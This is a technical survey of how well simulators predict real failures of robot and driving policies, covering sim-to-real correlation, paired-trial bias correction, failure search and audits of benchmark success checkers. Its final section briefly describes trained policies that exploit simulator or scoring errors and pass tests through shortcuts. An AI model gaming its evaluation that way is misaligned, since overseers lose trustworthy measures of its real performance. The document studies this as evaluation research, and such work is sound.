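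**The test conditions are often similar to the training data.** Wang and colleagues took their 20 starting positions per task from the world model's training conditions. Zhang and colleagues chose starting positions that covered about the same range as their policies' training data. Jeon and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested in other environments, but with the same robot set-up. A search for failures deliberately moves towards unusual conditions, where a learned simulator has little training data. None of these correlations was measured on conditions selected by a falsification method.

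HF-WM's test was also easier than predicting the performance of a new policy, for which no recorded actions exist. The world model received the recorded actions from each session, so the policy did not react to the generated images. Later actions can reveal how earlier ones turned out, because a robot that misses an object may reach for it again.

The average error of 2.4 points corresponds to a total difference of 13 successes over the 540 sessions, so at least 13 verdicts were wrong. The number could be much larger, because a success mistaken for a failure cancels a failure mistaken for a success. Tu and colleagues show some sessions where the verdicts disagree, but do not report what share of all verdicts match.

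### Whether the same changes cause failures

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares more than average success. It covers nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The researchers deliberately changed the visual conditions, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled, and measured which change hurt each policy most. The sensitivity of a policy to a change d is

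I_d = (S_max − S_d)/(S_max − S_min)

S_d is the policy's success rate under that change, and S_max and S_min are its highest and lowest success rates under any of the changes. If a policy succeeds in 80% of runs with visual changes, 70% with reworded instructions, 60% with moved objects and 40% with unseen objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The averages over five policies were:

| | Visual conditions | Moved objects | Reworded instructions | Unseen objects |
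|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

On the real robot, unseen objects reduced every policy's success rate the most. In VLA-Arena, moved objects caused the largest drop, and unseen objects had much less effect. An engineer who used VLA-Arena to plan a repair would probably collect training data with objects in new positions and leave the more serious weakness unfixed. Yet VLA-Arena's average correlation with real success rates was 0.725, close to REALM's 0.785. For reworded instructions, VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly, with an r of 0.987.

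The researchers argue that simulators that rank policies well also reproduce the pattern of failures, but they compared only three simulators, which is too few to establish a general rule. Each real success rate comes from about 45 runs, five per task, so its standard error can reach 7 percentage points and the order of similar policies is uncertain. The sensitivity measure also doesn't reflect the size of the effects, so a policy whose success rate falls from 80% to 78% can get the same scores as one whose rate falls to 10%.

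Briefly training the policies in REALM before testing them there raised the average r from 0.785 to 0.878 and moved the sensitivities closer to the real ones. A possible explanation is that some simulated failures happen only because the simulated images are unfamiliar to the policy. Too much of this training can make a policy memorise fixed movements, which hides its weaknesses. Even brief training changes θ, so if the robot will run the original policy, the simulation has tested a slightly different one.

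### Simulated failures on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) searched a simulator for dangerous situations, then staged some of the safe and unsafe cases with a real automated car on a test track. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of the safe ones stayed safe.

The false-alarm share, as defined above, was 37.5%. That is a good result for falsification, because a simulator saves a lot of track time if engineers have to stage only two simulated failures on average to see a real one. But the percentages match 5 of 8 and 14 of 15 cases, so the samples may have been very small.

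*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compared a small physical car with a virtual copy. The study disturbed the driving policies with corrupted camera images and with adversarial images, which are designed to mislead a network. Although the copy was close, only some test results carried over from the virtual car to the physical one. The study identifies kinds of test for which a physical run adds little, which is more useful to an engineer than a single figure for the whole simulator.

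The Gemini Robotics Team used the Veo-based model for red teaming, the deliberate search for unsafe behaviour, and then reproduced unsafe behaviour from the generated videos on a real robot arm. RADIUM had likewise recreated a predicted crash with a real race car. Reproducing a particular failure is stronger evidence that it is real than a correlation is, and it gives engineers a specific failure to repair. It doesn't show how many predicted failures would not have happened, unless the researchers report every case they tried. Nor can it reveal unsafe behaviour that the model never generated.

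### Simulators that disagree

When real tests are too expensive, engineers can at least compare two simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Abdessalem and colleagues, 2021) ran the same search for failures of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial driving simulators. Both searches found dangerous scenarios, but identical scenarios led to different safety violations and different movements of the cars and pedestrians in the two simulators.

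Robot simulators also give conflicting results. With changed visual conditions, the policy π₀-FAST came second of five in VLA-Arena, third in REALM and last in SIMPLER. It also came last on the real robot, so SIMPLER matched the real result here, although its average correlation with real results was the lowest of the three.

To check whether such differences come from the simulators using slightly different objects, the researchers replaced a banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies did not. They conclude that the simulator matters more than the object, but a single task in a single simulator is weak evidence for that.

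If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, because they can share a physics engine or leave out the same thing. Combining simulators can still help. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of two general-purpose driving simulators and predicted failures better than either simulator did alone. Those failures were of a virtual copy of a small car, so the comparison did not include a physical car.

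Some simulators also give different results when the same test is repeated, although the definition of a counterexample assumes that fixed values of θ and φ always produce the same run. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* why driving simulators built on game engines often break this assumption. In the CARLA simulator, the variation between repeated runs depended on the software settings and the computer's load. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that inconsistent results were common across five test set-ups in two widely used simulators and could considerably change what a randomised search found.

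When repeated runs of the same scenario give different results, a useless repair can look successful. Suppose a policy crashes in 30% of runs of a scenario. The search finds one of the crashes, and the engineer changes something irrelevant and reruns the scenario once. The policy still has a 70% chance of passing. Its chance of passing five reruns in a row is only 17%, so engineers should repeat every counterexample several times, both before and after the repair.

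### The share of real failures that simulation misses

For safety, the most important number is the share of real failures that simulation misses, but hardly anyone has measured it. Li, Luo and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether each pass in simulation is also a pass in reality.

The closest thing to a measurement is in the appendix of the soft-object study. Zhang and colleagues recorded the commands that the policies had sent to the real robot and replayed them in the simulator from the same starting positions. They then compared the outcomes run by run:

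| | Toy | Rope | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 106 | 276 | 63 |
| Failure in both | 132 | 77 | 111 |
| Failed only in reality | 37 | 28 | 1 |
| Failed only in simulation | 25 | 24 | 17 |
| Missed share | 22% | 27% | 1% |
| False-alarm share | 16% | 24% | 13% |

(The toy column adds up to 300 runs, although the text describes 320.)

For the rope, the real robot succeeded in 74.1% of runs and the simulated one in 75.1%. The averages were close because the simulator's missed failures and false alarms almost cancelled out, but it missed more than a quarter of the real failures. For the block, the real robot succeeded in 41.7% of runs and the simulated one in 33.3%, yet the simulator missed only one of the 112 real failures. The block simulator would therefore be better for a safety test, even though its average was less accurate.

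These shares do not carry over directly to ordinary simulated tests, because in a replay the robot repeats its recorded movements whatever happens, and the policy never sees a simulated image. A policy that does see the images might correct a small physical difference, so that the outcomes match again, or it might react to a slightly wrong colour and do something the real robot never did. Even a perfect simulator would produce some mismatches if the real outcome depends on tiny variations that nobody recorded.

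The test-track results of Fremont and colleagues cannot supply the missed share by themselves, because the researchers chose how many safe and unsafe cases to stage. Let u be the share of all situations that are unsafe in simulation. Real failures then come from two groups, and the missed share is

0.067·(1 − u) / [0.067·(1 − u) + 0.625·u]

where 0.067 is the share of simulated safe cases that were unsafe on the track. If half of all situations are unsafe in simulation, the simulator misses 10% of real failures. If only 1% are, it misses 91%, because the safe group is so much larger that even a small error rate in it outweighs everything else. The second figure assumes that the staged safe cases were typical of all safe ones. If the researchers had picked mostly borderline cases, the true share would be lower. Still, the example shows that a 93.3% agreement on safe cases, which sounds reassuring,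 can go together with missing most real failures when failures are rare.

World models are likely to miss failures because they are trained mostly on successful demonstrations, which show few objects slipping or falling. Tu and colleagues compared how faithfully several models followed the robot's commands in 100 successful and 100 failed runs. OSCAR, one of the better models, had an error of 0.445 on successful runs and 0.712 on failed ones. In one example from HF-WM before its extra training, the gripper opened but the cup stayed in the air.

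Tu and colleagues reduced the difference by altering the commands of successful runs, for example so that the gripper opened too early. They then rewarded the model for physically plausible videos that followed the new commands. HF-WM's two errors were almost equal, at 0.328 and 0.336, but they aren't fully comparable because the successful and failed runs came from different collections. The altered commands also had no matching real videos, so the researchers used another AI model to judge plausibility. A plausible video may still be wrong, for example if it shows a cup falling when the real gripper would have held it.

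In simulation, the replayed block task and SimFoundry's dishware task both showed more failures than the real trials did. But ManiGuard's simulator showed none of the real arm's safety violations, a missed share of 100%, though the simulated and real scenes were only roughly matched, which limits the comparison.

Measuring the missed share properly requires a collection of real failures. For each one, engineers run the policy in the simulator from the same starting conditions and count how often it also fails there. With 100 real failures and a true missed share of 20%, the standard error would be 4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues had 386 failures because their policies failed in 43% of real runs. A policy that fails once in a thousand runs would need about 100,000 real runs to produce 100 failures. Weaker policies would produce failures sooner, but those failures may be of a different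 kind.

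## Correcting simulator predictions with a few real trials

An engineer who can run many simulations but only a few real trials can use the real trials to measure the simulator's bias and remove it. Engineers usually do this with paired trials, running the same policy from the same starting conditions once in simulation and once in reality.

### The paired-trial estimator

Suppose a robot arm drops its object in 10% of 10,000 simulated runs. The engineer then runs 50 paired trials, with conditions drawn from the prior:

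| | Drop in simulation | No drop in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in reality | 5 | 4 |
| No drop in reality | 1 | 40 |

The real arm dropped the object in 9 of the 50 trials (18%) and the simulated arm in 6 (12%), so on these pairs the simulated rate is 6 percentage points too low. Adding 6 points to the 10% from the large simulation gives a corrected estimate of 16%. The estimate is lower than the 18% from the real trials because the 50 conditions happened to be slightly harder than average: the simulated arm dropped the object in 12% of them, compared with 10% in the large simulation.

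Let Rᵢ and Sᵢ equal 1 if pair i failed in reality and in simulation, and 0 otherwise. Let S′ⱼ be the outcome of the j-th additional simulated run. With n pairs and N additional runs, the estimate is

P̂ = (1/N)·Σ S′ⱼ + (1/n)·Σ (Rᵢ − Sᵢ)

The estimate is correct on average however biased the simulator is, because the same bias enters both terms with opposite signs. This only works if the pairs and the additional runs draw their conditions from the same prior. The variance of the estimate is

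Var(P̂) = Var(S)/N + Var(R − S)/n

The engineer can easily run enough simulations to make the first term negligible. The remaining term depends on how often the two outcomes differ. In the example, the standard error is 4.4 points, compared with 5.4 points for the 50 real trials alone.

If the outcomes differ too often, Var(R − S) exceeds Var(R), and the engineer would do better without the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this by multiplying every simulated outcome by a weight β. They show that the best β gives a variance of

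(Var(R)/n)·(1 − ρ²·N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of the same pair. With unlimited simulation, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², and the number of real trials needed for a given precision falls by the same factor:

| Correlation ρ | Real trials needed, compared with no simulator |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

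This ρ is the correlation between single runs, and it can be much lower than the correlation between the average success rates of several policies. In the soft-object study by Zhang and colleagues, the correlation across policies was at least 0.9 for the toy, the rope and the block. The run-by-run correlations, calculated from the counts in their replays, were only 0.59, 0.66 and 0.81. At those values, the correction would reduce the number of real trials needed by 34%, 44% and 66%.

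For rare failures, ρ follows from the two error shares of the simulator:

ρ² ≈ (1 − missed share)·(1 − false-alarm share)

The braking simulator that uses a delay of 0.3 s instead of the real 0.4 s raises no false alarms but misses 91% of the real crashes, so ρ² is 0.09 and ρ is 0.3. Measuring the real collision rate of 0.027 to within 10% would take about 3,600 real emergency stops without this simulator and 3,300 with it. The simulator's stopping distances are always 1.5 m too short, so for the average stopping distance ρ is 1, and one pair of real and simulated stops is enough to correct the error completely.

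### How many real trials the correction saves

Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast across their experiments. One experiment used an Nvidia simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, with 138 pairs at intersections and 781 additional simulated runs. For the average closest distance to another vehicle, ρ was 0.995 and the variance fell by 83%. Real drives alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision. Unlimited simulation would have cut the variance by 99%, so more simulated runs would have helped here.

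In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to follow commanded speeds. Over 200 pairs, its simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and the correction lowered the variance by 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but with only 150 pairs left for the estimate, the variance was 6% lower than with real trials alone. Luo and colleagues say this is equivalent to running 38% more real tests. A 6% lower variance is equivalent to only about 6% more tests, so they apparently didn't count the trials used for training.

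Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply the unweighted estimator to robot arms in a method called SureSim. The estimator comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many machine predictions, such as a few galaxies classified by people with many classified by a computer. SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials, whereas intervals based on a standard error are reliable only with enough data. In a test that used a second simulator in place of the real world, Badithela and colleagues found that the intervals from Luo and colleagues' method could become less reliable as the number of simulated runs grew.

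The hardware tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and a 3D model of each made from a single photograph. One policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, had to put other objects on the plate. Another, π₀, was trained further on seven objects and had to put objects into a box. Runs could earn partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp alone. To raise the correlation between real and simulated scores, the researchers gave the real and simulated policy the same random seed and averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly shifted starting positions. Every estimate used 60 pairs of real and simulated results.

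| Policy | ρ | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Based on the variances alone, the expected savings in the first two rows would be 48% and 35%. The guaranteed intervals save less, probably because they must allow for extreme differences that did not appear in the 60 pairs.

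Simulation did not help in the last row, where the real robot almost always succeeded and the few points it lost were unrelated to those lost in simulation. Adding simulated runs to such data at full weight doubles the variance. This row is the most relevant to failure prediction because a policy that is nearly ready for use also fails rarely.

The additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the 120 real ones, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to these experiments. For π₀ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects but 0.77 on the additional ones. This difference lowers the estimate of the real score to about 0.78, while the real trials averaged 0.83.

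Pairing can be difficult. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* notes that engineers may have to place the same box in the same position in simulation and in reality, and that some real situations have no reliable simulated counterpart. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, propose a method that doesn't need pairs. It gives a real trial more weight when a varied set of simulators confidently predicts whether the result will be above or below the average so far. The weighting introduces bias, so the method beats a plain average only when it reduces the variance by more than the square of that bias.

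### Finding failures where the simulator predicts safety

A corrected failure rate does not tell an engineer which conditions cause the failures that the simulator missed. Parashar and colleagues look for those conditions directly, with a fixed budget of real trials:

1. Run the policy in simulation over a grid of environment parameters φ, with different amounts of added noise. Mark every φ that fails without noise, or at all the noise levels tried, as a predicted failure.
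2. Run the first real trials outside this region, where the simulator predicts safety. Choose conditions that take the simulated system through many different states, and spread them out.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the cost, using simulated results from the predicted-failure region and real results from the rest. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates the cost at an untried φ from the results at nearby ones.
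4. Run the next real trial where the fitted model predicts safety, as far as possible from earlier trials. Refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

For the braking car, the simulator predicts a safe stop at every friction above 0.56. A real stop at 0.58 would overshoot by 0.8 m, and one at 0.65 would end 1.4 m short of the obstacle. A straight line between these two results crosses zero at 0.605, close to the real boundary of 0.604. Two real trials are enough here because each one measures the distance by which the car failed or passed.

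The researchers tested the method on two machines. A robot arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target, and φ was the block's starting position. The simulator left out the arm's limited reach. A one-tenth-scale race car had to follow a winding path, and φ consisted of the path's width and the car's speed. Its simulator left out the tyres' sideways slip at higher speeds. The method had a budget of 20 real trials for the arm and 30 for the car.

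They then ran 20 further real tests per task under randomly chosen conditions. Accuracy here means the share of real failures and, separately, the share of real safe runs that the model had predicted correctly.

| Task | Model fitted to | Real failures predicted | Real safe runs predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | simulation only | 11% | 91% |
| Pushing a block | simulation and 20 real trials | 89% | 82% |
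| Model car | simulation only | 36% | 100% |
| Model car | simulation and 30 real trials | 100% | 100% |

Simulation alone missed 89% of the arm's failures and 64% of the car's. The reported percentages match 1 of 9 failures detected for the arm and 4 of 11 for the car before correction, and 8 of 9 and 11 of 11 after it. Even with 11 out of 11, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 72%, but the improvement in both tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

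It is less clear how much the simulator contributed to this success. The paper compares the method only with simulation alone, not with a Gaussian process fitted to the same number of real trials. Because there were two parameters and about half of all test runs failed, 20 or 30 well-placed real trials might have been enough without the simulator.

The method also never repeats a simulated failure on the real machine, so it does not correct the model's false alarms. The arm's accuracy on safe runs fell from 91% to 82%, or one more false alarm among 11 runs. The real trials are deliberately not a random sample, so averaging their results would not give a valid failure rate.

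### Bounding the simulator's error in each step

Some methods measure how far the simulator can be off and then test the policy with errors of that size. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, do this for single time steps:

1. Drive the real robot to a random position, give it a random command and record its state one step later.
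2. Calculate the simulator's prediction for the same step and measure the distance between the two states.
3. Repeat this N times and keep the largest distance, Λ.
4. Add a random disturbance of up to Λ to every simulated step, and test the policy in this rougher simulator.

The 3/N rule applies here too, so after 600 measurements an engineer can say with 95% confidence that Λ covers at least 99.5% of steps.

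Akella and colleagues took 600 measurements on small wheeled robots and 100 on a four-legged one. They adjusted the policies in the rougher simulators until at least 99% of simulated runs were safe, again with 95% confidence. The policies then steered the real robots around obstacles without a crash in 40 runs with the wheeled robots and 10 with the four-legged one. Forty runs without a crash show only that the wheeled robots' failure rate is below about 7%.

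The wheeled robots' Λ was 0.198, in a measure that mixes metres and radians, although these robots move less than 7 mm per step. The added disturbances may have been much larger than the usual real errors, which would help explain the clean record.

The bound requires independent measurements from one fixed distribution that covers the conditions of later use. Random commands in an open arena may not resemble those a policy gives near an obstacle. A bound that holds for nearly all single steps can also be exceeded in most runs. If 0.5% of steps exceed Λ independently, only 37% of 200-step runs stay within it throughout.

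Random disturbances also partly cancel over a run, while a real error such as late braking always acts in the same direction. The paper argues, without proof, that a policy that is safe in the rougher simulator should probably be safe in reality.

Other bounds rely on an assumed size for the sim-to-real gap. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* notes that such a bound is valid only if the assumption is correct, and that a cautious assumption makes the bound less informative.

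### Conditions that the real trials did not include

Pairs collected on dry roads correct the simulator for dry roads, but they can't correct for brakes that respond more slowly in the cold. Luo and colleagues add that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations, which violates the assumption that the pairs follow the prior.

The correction also applies to only one policy, because a simulator can be less accurate for one policy than for another, as with the braking policies. An engineer who repairs a policy therefore needs new pairs for the repaired version. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies the idea during training instead, combining plentiful simulated data with experience that the real robot keeps collecting. The paper warns that simply mixing the two kinds of data fails when the simulator is badly biased.

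Rare failures are the hardest to correct for, since a small set of pairs will usually contain none. The outcomes of the original braking car and its simulated copy differ in only 2.4% of emergency stops, so there is a 29% chance that 50 pairs all agree. The correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at the simulated 0.0025, about a tenth of the real rate. The standard error calculated from the pairs is also zero, which makes the result look precise. An interval valid for small samples avoids this false precision, but after 50 matching pairs it still includes differences of several percentage points. For the repaired car, the outcomes differ in only about four stops per million, too few for any practical number of pairs to reveal.

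Engineers can observe more failures in the same number of real trials by favoring conditions that are dangerous in simulation, then using importance weights to correct for that choice. Mahboob and colleagues describe this as the usual role of simulators in importance sampling for robots. But it leaves fewer real trials for conditions that look safe in simulation, where the failures missed by the simulator occur. Parashar and colleagues test those conditions, and could cover them in 20 or 30 trials because they had only two parameters. The drone formation has 1,280 wind parameters, so the same number of trials would leave almost all of the seemingly safe conditions untested.

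## Failures that simulator-based search cannot anticipate

Real trials correct a simulator only for conditions that somebody thought to try, and a search covers only what the simulator can vary. The argument that some failures escape every such search has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A search visits only runs that the simulator can produce.
2. Some real failures depend on something that the simulator leaves out or holds fixed.
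3. For some of these failures, nothing that the simulator can vary has the same effect.
4. Those failures therefore never appear in the search, however long it runs.

Let u stand for everything the simulator leaves out, and u₀ for the value built into it, such as "all cables are connected". Even a simulator with no other error then computes

J(θ, φ) = J_real(θ, φ, u₀)

Changing φ never changes u, so a failure that needs a different u stays out of reach unless some φ has the same effect.

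A search stays inside its simulator by definition, and it is hard to deny that every simulator leaves something out. Aljalbout and colleagues call perfect fidelity computationally infeasible for realistic robots. The argument's weak point is its claim that nothing else in the simulator can take the place of the missing factor.

### When another parameter can stand in for the missing fault

Suppose the braking car's computer sends the braking command as a data packet over an internal network and repeats it every 0.1 s until the brakes respond. Each lost packet delays braking by another 0.1 s. The simulator doesn't model the network, but it can reproduce the effect of lost packets exactly if it can vary the brake delay. At a friction of 0.70, the car still stops in time after two lost packets. After three, the delay is 0.6 s, and the car needs 25.4 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 2.3 m/s.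 A search over brake delays finds this collision.

The search still gets the failure rate wrong. If the prior for the delay is normal with a mean of 0.3 s and a standard deviation of 0.05 s, the estimated probability of a delay long enough to cause a collision at this friction is about 2 in 100 million. But if an ageing connector interrupts the network for 0.3 s in one emergency stop out of 10,000, the true rate is 5,000 times higher. Slow hydraulics would produce the same 0.6 s delay, so the counterexample doesn't identify the cause, and an engineer might replace a brake pump instead of the connector.

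Other faults have no such substitute. If the cable comes off entirely, the command never arrives, and no plausible delay has that effect. Many real robots also have a fallback that gradually stops them when they lose contact for too long. Aljalbout and colleagues note that these fallbacks can make a robot freeze or move jerkily, and that simulators almost never include them. A simulated delay only makes the policy act late, so it cannot reproduce a fallback, during which the robot no longer follows its policy.

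Random noise can substitute for a fault the simulator doesn't model, provided it disturbs the system in a similar way. Real depth cameras lose data along the edges of objects, in patterns that depend on the surface, while many simulators add Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. A policy could tolerate a lot of this simulated noise and still knock over a cup whose rim is missing from the real image.

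### Faults in hardware and software

Dawson and colleagues name loose cables and dropped packets among the things simulators leave out, and Aljalbout and colleagues add worn parts, motors and sensors that change with temperature, and electronics that cap the current to protect a motor. Some of the omissions are safety features. Laboratories often give a real robot virtual walls, which are software limits on where it may move, but leave them out of the simulator. A policy that moves the arm past one of these limits passes in simulation, but the real arm stops partway through the motion, still holding whatever it is carrying.

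A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real control computer, cables and motor electronics to a simulated world. It catches many of these faults because it uses the real network instead of a model of it. But it won't reveal a connector that works loose after six months of vibration. A fail-safe design protects better against such faults than any search. Trains, for example, use air pressure in a pipe to keep their brakes released, so a burst pipe or any other loss of pressure applies the brakes, even if nobody foresaw the cause.

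### Situations that nobody listed

A simulator with accurate physics can still lack a whole kind of situation. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which turns dashcam videos into driving simulations, uses road works as its main example. Road works can combine unusual objects such as barrels and temporary signs, workers who direct traffic by hand, and lane closures that contradict the map.

An ordinary simulator has substitutes for some of the objects it doesn't model. A barrel in the lane, for example, is much like any other stationary obstacle. But a simulated pedestrian at the roadside can't stand in for a worker holding a stop sign, because the right response depends on what the sign means. If the simulator has no such signs, its tests can't reveal that a policy ignores them.

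Recording more traffic fills these gaps slowly, since each additional hour shows mostly common scenes. *VZCrash* (2026), a dataset of crashes recorded by motion sensors, reports that in 48 hours, about 123,000 vehicles produced 735,000 events such as hard braking. Reviewers checked only the 1,000 events that trained models rated most likely to be crashes and confirmed 143, so the true number may be higher. Still, even a large fleet records few crashes in two days, and far fewer of any particular kind.

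Engineers can at least estimate how much they have not yet seen. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the probability that the next situation will be of a new kind:

P(new kind) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (situations recorded)

If safety drivers have taken over 2,000 times, and 60 kinds of situation appear exactly once in the records, about 3% of future takeovers will involve a kind that isn't in the records. This estimate assumes that the situations are independent and that traffic doesn't change. It doesn't identify the new kinds, so the best protection is a vehicle that slows down or asks for help when its surroundings look unfamiliar. After a new kind occurs, engineers can add it to the simulator as a parameter.

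### People and fleets that react to the system

Engineers measure people's behaviour before releasing a system, but the release can change that behaviour. The prior p(φ) then depends on the policy and becomes p(φ; θ). A simulation that uses the old prior estimates the failure rate among people who have never encountered the system.

Suppose the car drives at 15 m/s and brakes as soon as a pedestrian steps into the road. At a friction of 0.70, it needs 20.9 m to stop. If people step out 35 m ahead on average, with a standard deviation of 5 m, about one in 420 steps out too close for the car to stop in time. Once people learn that the car always brakes for them, they may accept smaller gaps. If the average falls to 30 m, one in 29 steps out too close. A simulator that varies the gap can reproduce these collisions but can't predict that they will become 14 times as frequent.

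A large fleet can also change its own environment. German rules once required rooftop solar systems to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency passed 50.2 hertz. Testing one system on a simulated grid would not have revealed a problem, because a single system disconnecting was harmless. But by 2012, Germany had so many systems that a simultaneous shutdown could have removed more power than the European grid kept in reserve, and a federal ordinance required the systems to be converted.

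Engineers can expose simultaneous reactions of this kind by simulating thousands of copies of the same policy together. To learn how people react, they have little choice but to release the system in stages and measure people's behaviour again at each stage.

### Changes after testing

A prior that is accurate at the time of the test can also be wrong a year later. If worn tyres lower the braking car's average friction from 0.70 to 0.67, its failure rate rises more than fivefold, from 0.0025 to about 0.0135, even though the policy and its software have not changed.

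Measurements reveal a change such as tyre wear sooner than collisions do, just as they reveal simulator errors sooner. In 20 emergency stops with worn tyres, the chance of at least one collision is 24%, but the average of 20 friction measurements has a standard error of 0.011, so a drop of 0.03 is fairly easy to detect. Engineers can monitor the quantities that the simulation relied on, such as friction and brake delay, and repeat the search when one of them leaves its tested range. A software update also calls for a new search.

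### Outcomes that the cost does not count

The remaining failures could all happen in the simulator, but engineers set up the search in a way that misses them. For example, the cost function may give a bad run a good score.

Robot benchmarks usually score a run with a success checker, a short program that uses the positions of simulated objects to determine whether the robot has done its task. Developers often test the checker on expert demonstrations, which rarely contain half-finished work. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) audited checkers for phantom successes, in which the checker accepts a run that did not follow the instruction, and silent failures, in which the checker rejects a run that followed it.

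Their method, SimAudit, uses a language-model agent and works in four steps:

1. The agent reads the instruction and the checker's code, and writes down separately what each of them requires.
2. It proposes up to four situations per task in which the two should disagree.
3. It creates each situation in the unmodified simulator and records the checker's verdict.
4. A second model, which never sees the code, looks at rendered images and judges whether the robot really did the task.

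In one task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The checker requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the gripper to have received the command to open. It doesn't check the object's height. The agent had the robot hold a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand and sent the open command, and the checker reported success while the gripper still held the mouse.

The agent proposed 568 situations across 142 tasks in three benchmarks. The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. Visual review and the removal of duplicates left 61 separate defects in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all 61.

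| Benchmark | Phantom successes | Silent failures | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | reads an indirect signal, such as the gripper command |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | accepts too large an area |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | requires something the instruction doesn't mention |

The researchers then repaired the checkers and rescored the same runs of published policies. The largest change was for the VPP policy on RoboDojo, where 9.1% of verdicts flipped and the success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. The policies' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks, so the original checkers were good enough for ranking these policies.

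They were less suitable for estimating failure rates. On RoboTwin 2.0, the success rate of the policy LingBot-VA fell only from 93.1% to 90.0%, but its failure rate rose by almost half, from 6.9% to 10.0%. Success rates on single tasks changed far more. In a bell-ringing task, the policy X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper usually stopped above the bell without touching it.

A search for failures counts every phantom success as a safe run, so the repair never corrects it. Silent failures can lead to useless repairs. For example, the checker for one RoboTwin task rejects a stapler that lies on the right mat but is turned by 5°. An engineer who trusted this checker would train the robot to correct the angle, even though the task didn't ask for that.

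The 61 defects are a minimum, because the agent tried only a few situations per task. The audit also judges checkers against the instruction, so a repaired checker can still report success when a robot puts the mouse on the stand but knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention. Finding this kind of harm requires a separate score for side effects.

Driving tests that count only collisions can miss other failures. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) instead trains an adversary to lower the driving policy's total reward. Besides crashes, the adversary found cases where cars stalled at intersections or left their planned route, which a search for collisions would have recorded as safe.

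### Events that the prior makes negligible

RADIUM and adaptive stress testing both favour failures that are likely under the prior. This keeps the results plausible, but a badly chosen prior can make both methods miss a failure that the simulator models accurately. The braking car's prior puts ice (friction 0.10) 12 standard deviations below the mean, at a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³³, so neither method would return an icy road.

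Suppose one emergency stop in 1,000 actually happens on ice, which the old prior left out. The total failure rate then rises from 0.0025 to about 0.0035, and nearly three in ten collisions happen on ice. In those, the car hits the obstacle at 13.6 m/s, compared with 2.4 m/s in the typical collision under the old prior, so they are the collisions most likely to kill someone.

The bell curve causes this error because it falls off so quickly. Engineers can add a second component to the prior for rare conditions, even if they can only guess its weight. They can also run a second search that ignores the prior but stays within physical limits, then judge for themselves which results are plausible. The driving adversary is a step toward this kind of search. Its events are less likely under a standard traffic model than those of the comparison methods, and its realism score is comparable.

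According to the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a search that maximises a proxy for danger can produce scenes that could never happen, or settle on a few kinds of extreme case.

### Policies that exploit the simulator or recognise the test

Training can lead a policy to exploit errors in the simulator, as with the robots that slid along simulated walls, or errors in the scoring. Song and colleagues cite an earlier manual audit of robot benchmarks that found tasks a robot could pass without grasping anything. A search in the same simulator can't expose such a policy, because the shortcut works in every run. A search in a second simulator is more likely to expose it, provided that the second simulator's scoring code was also written separately.

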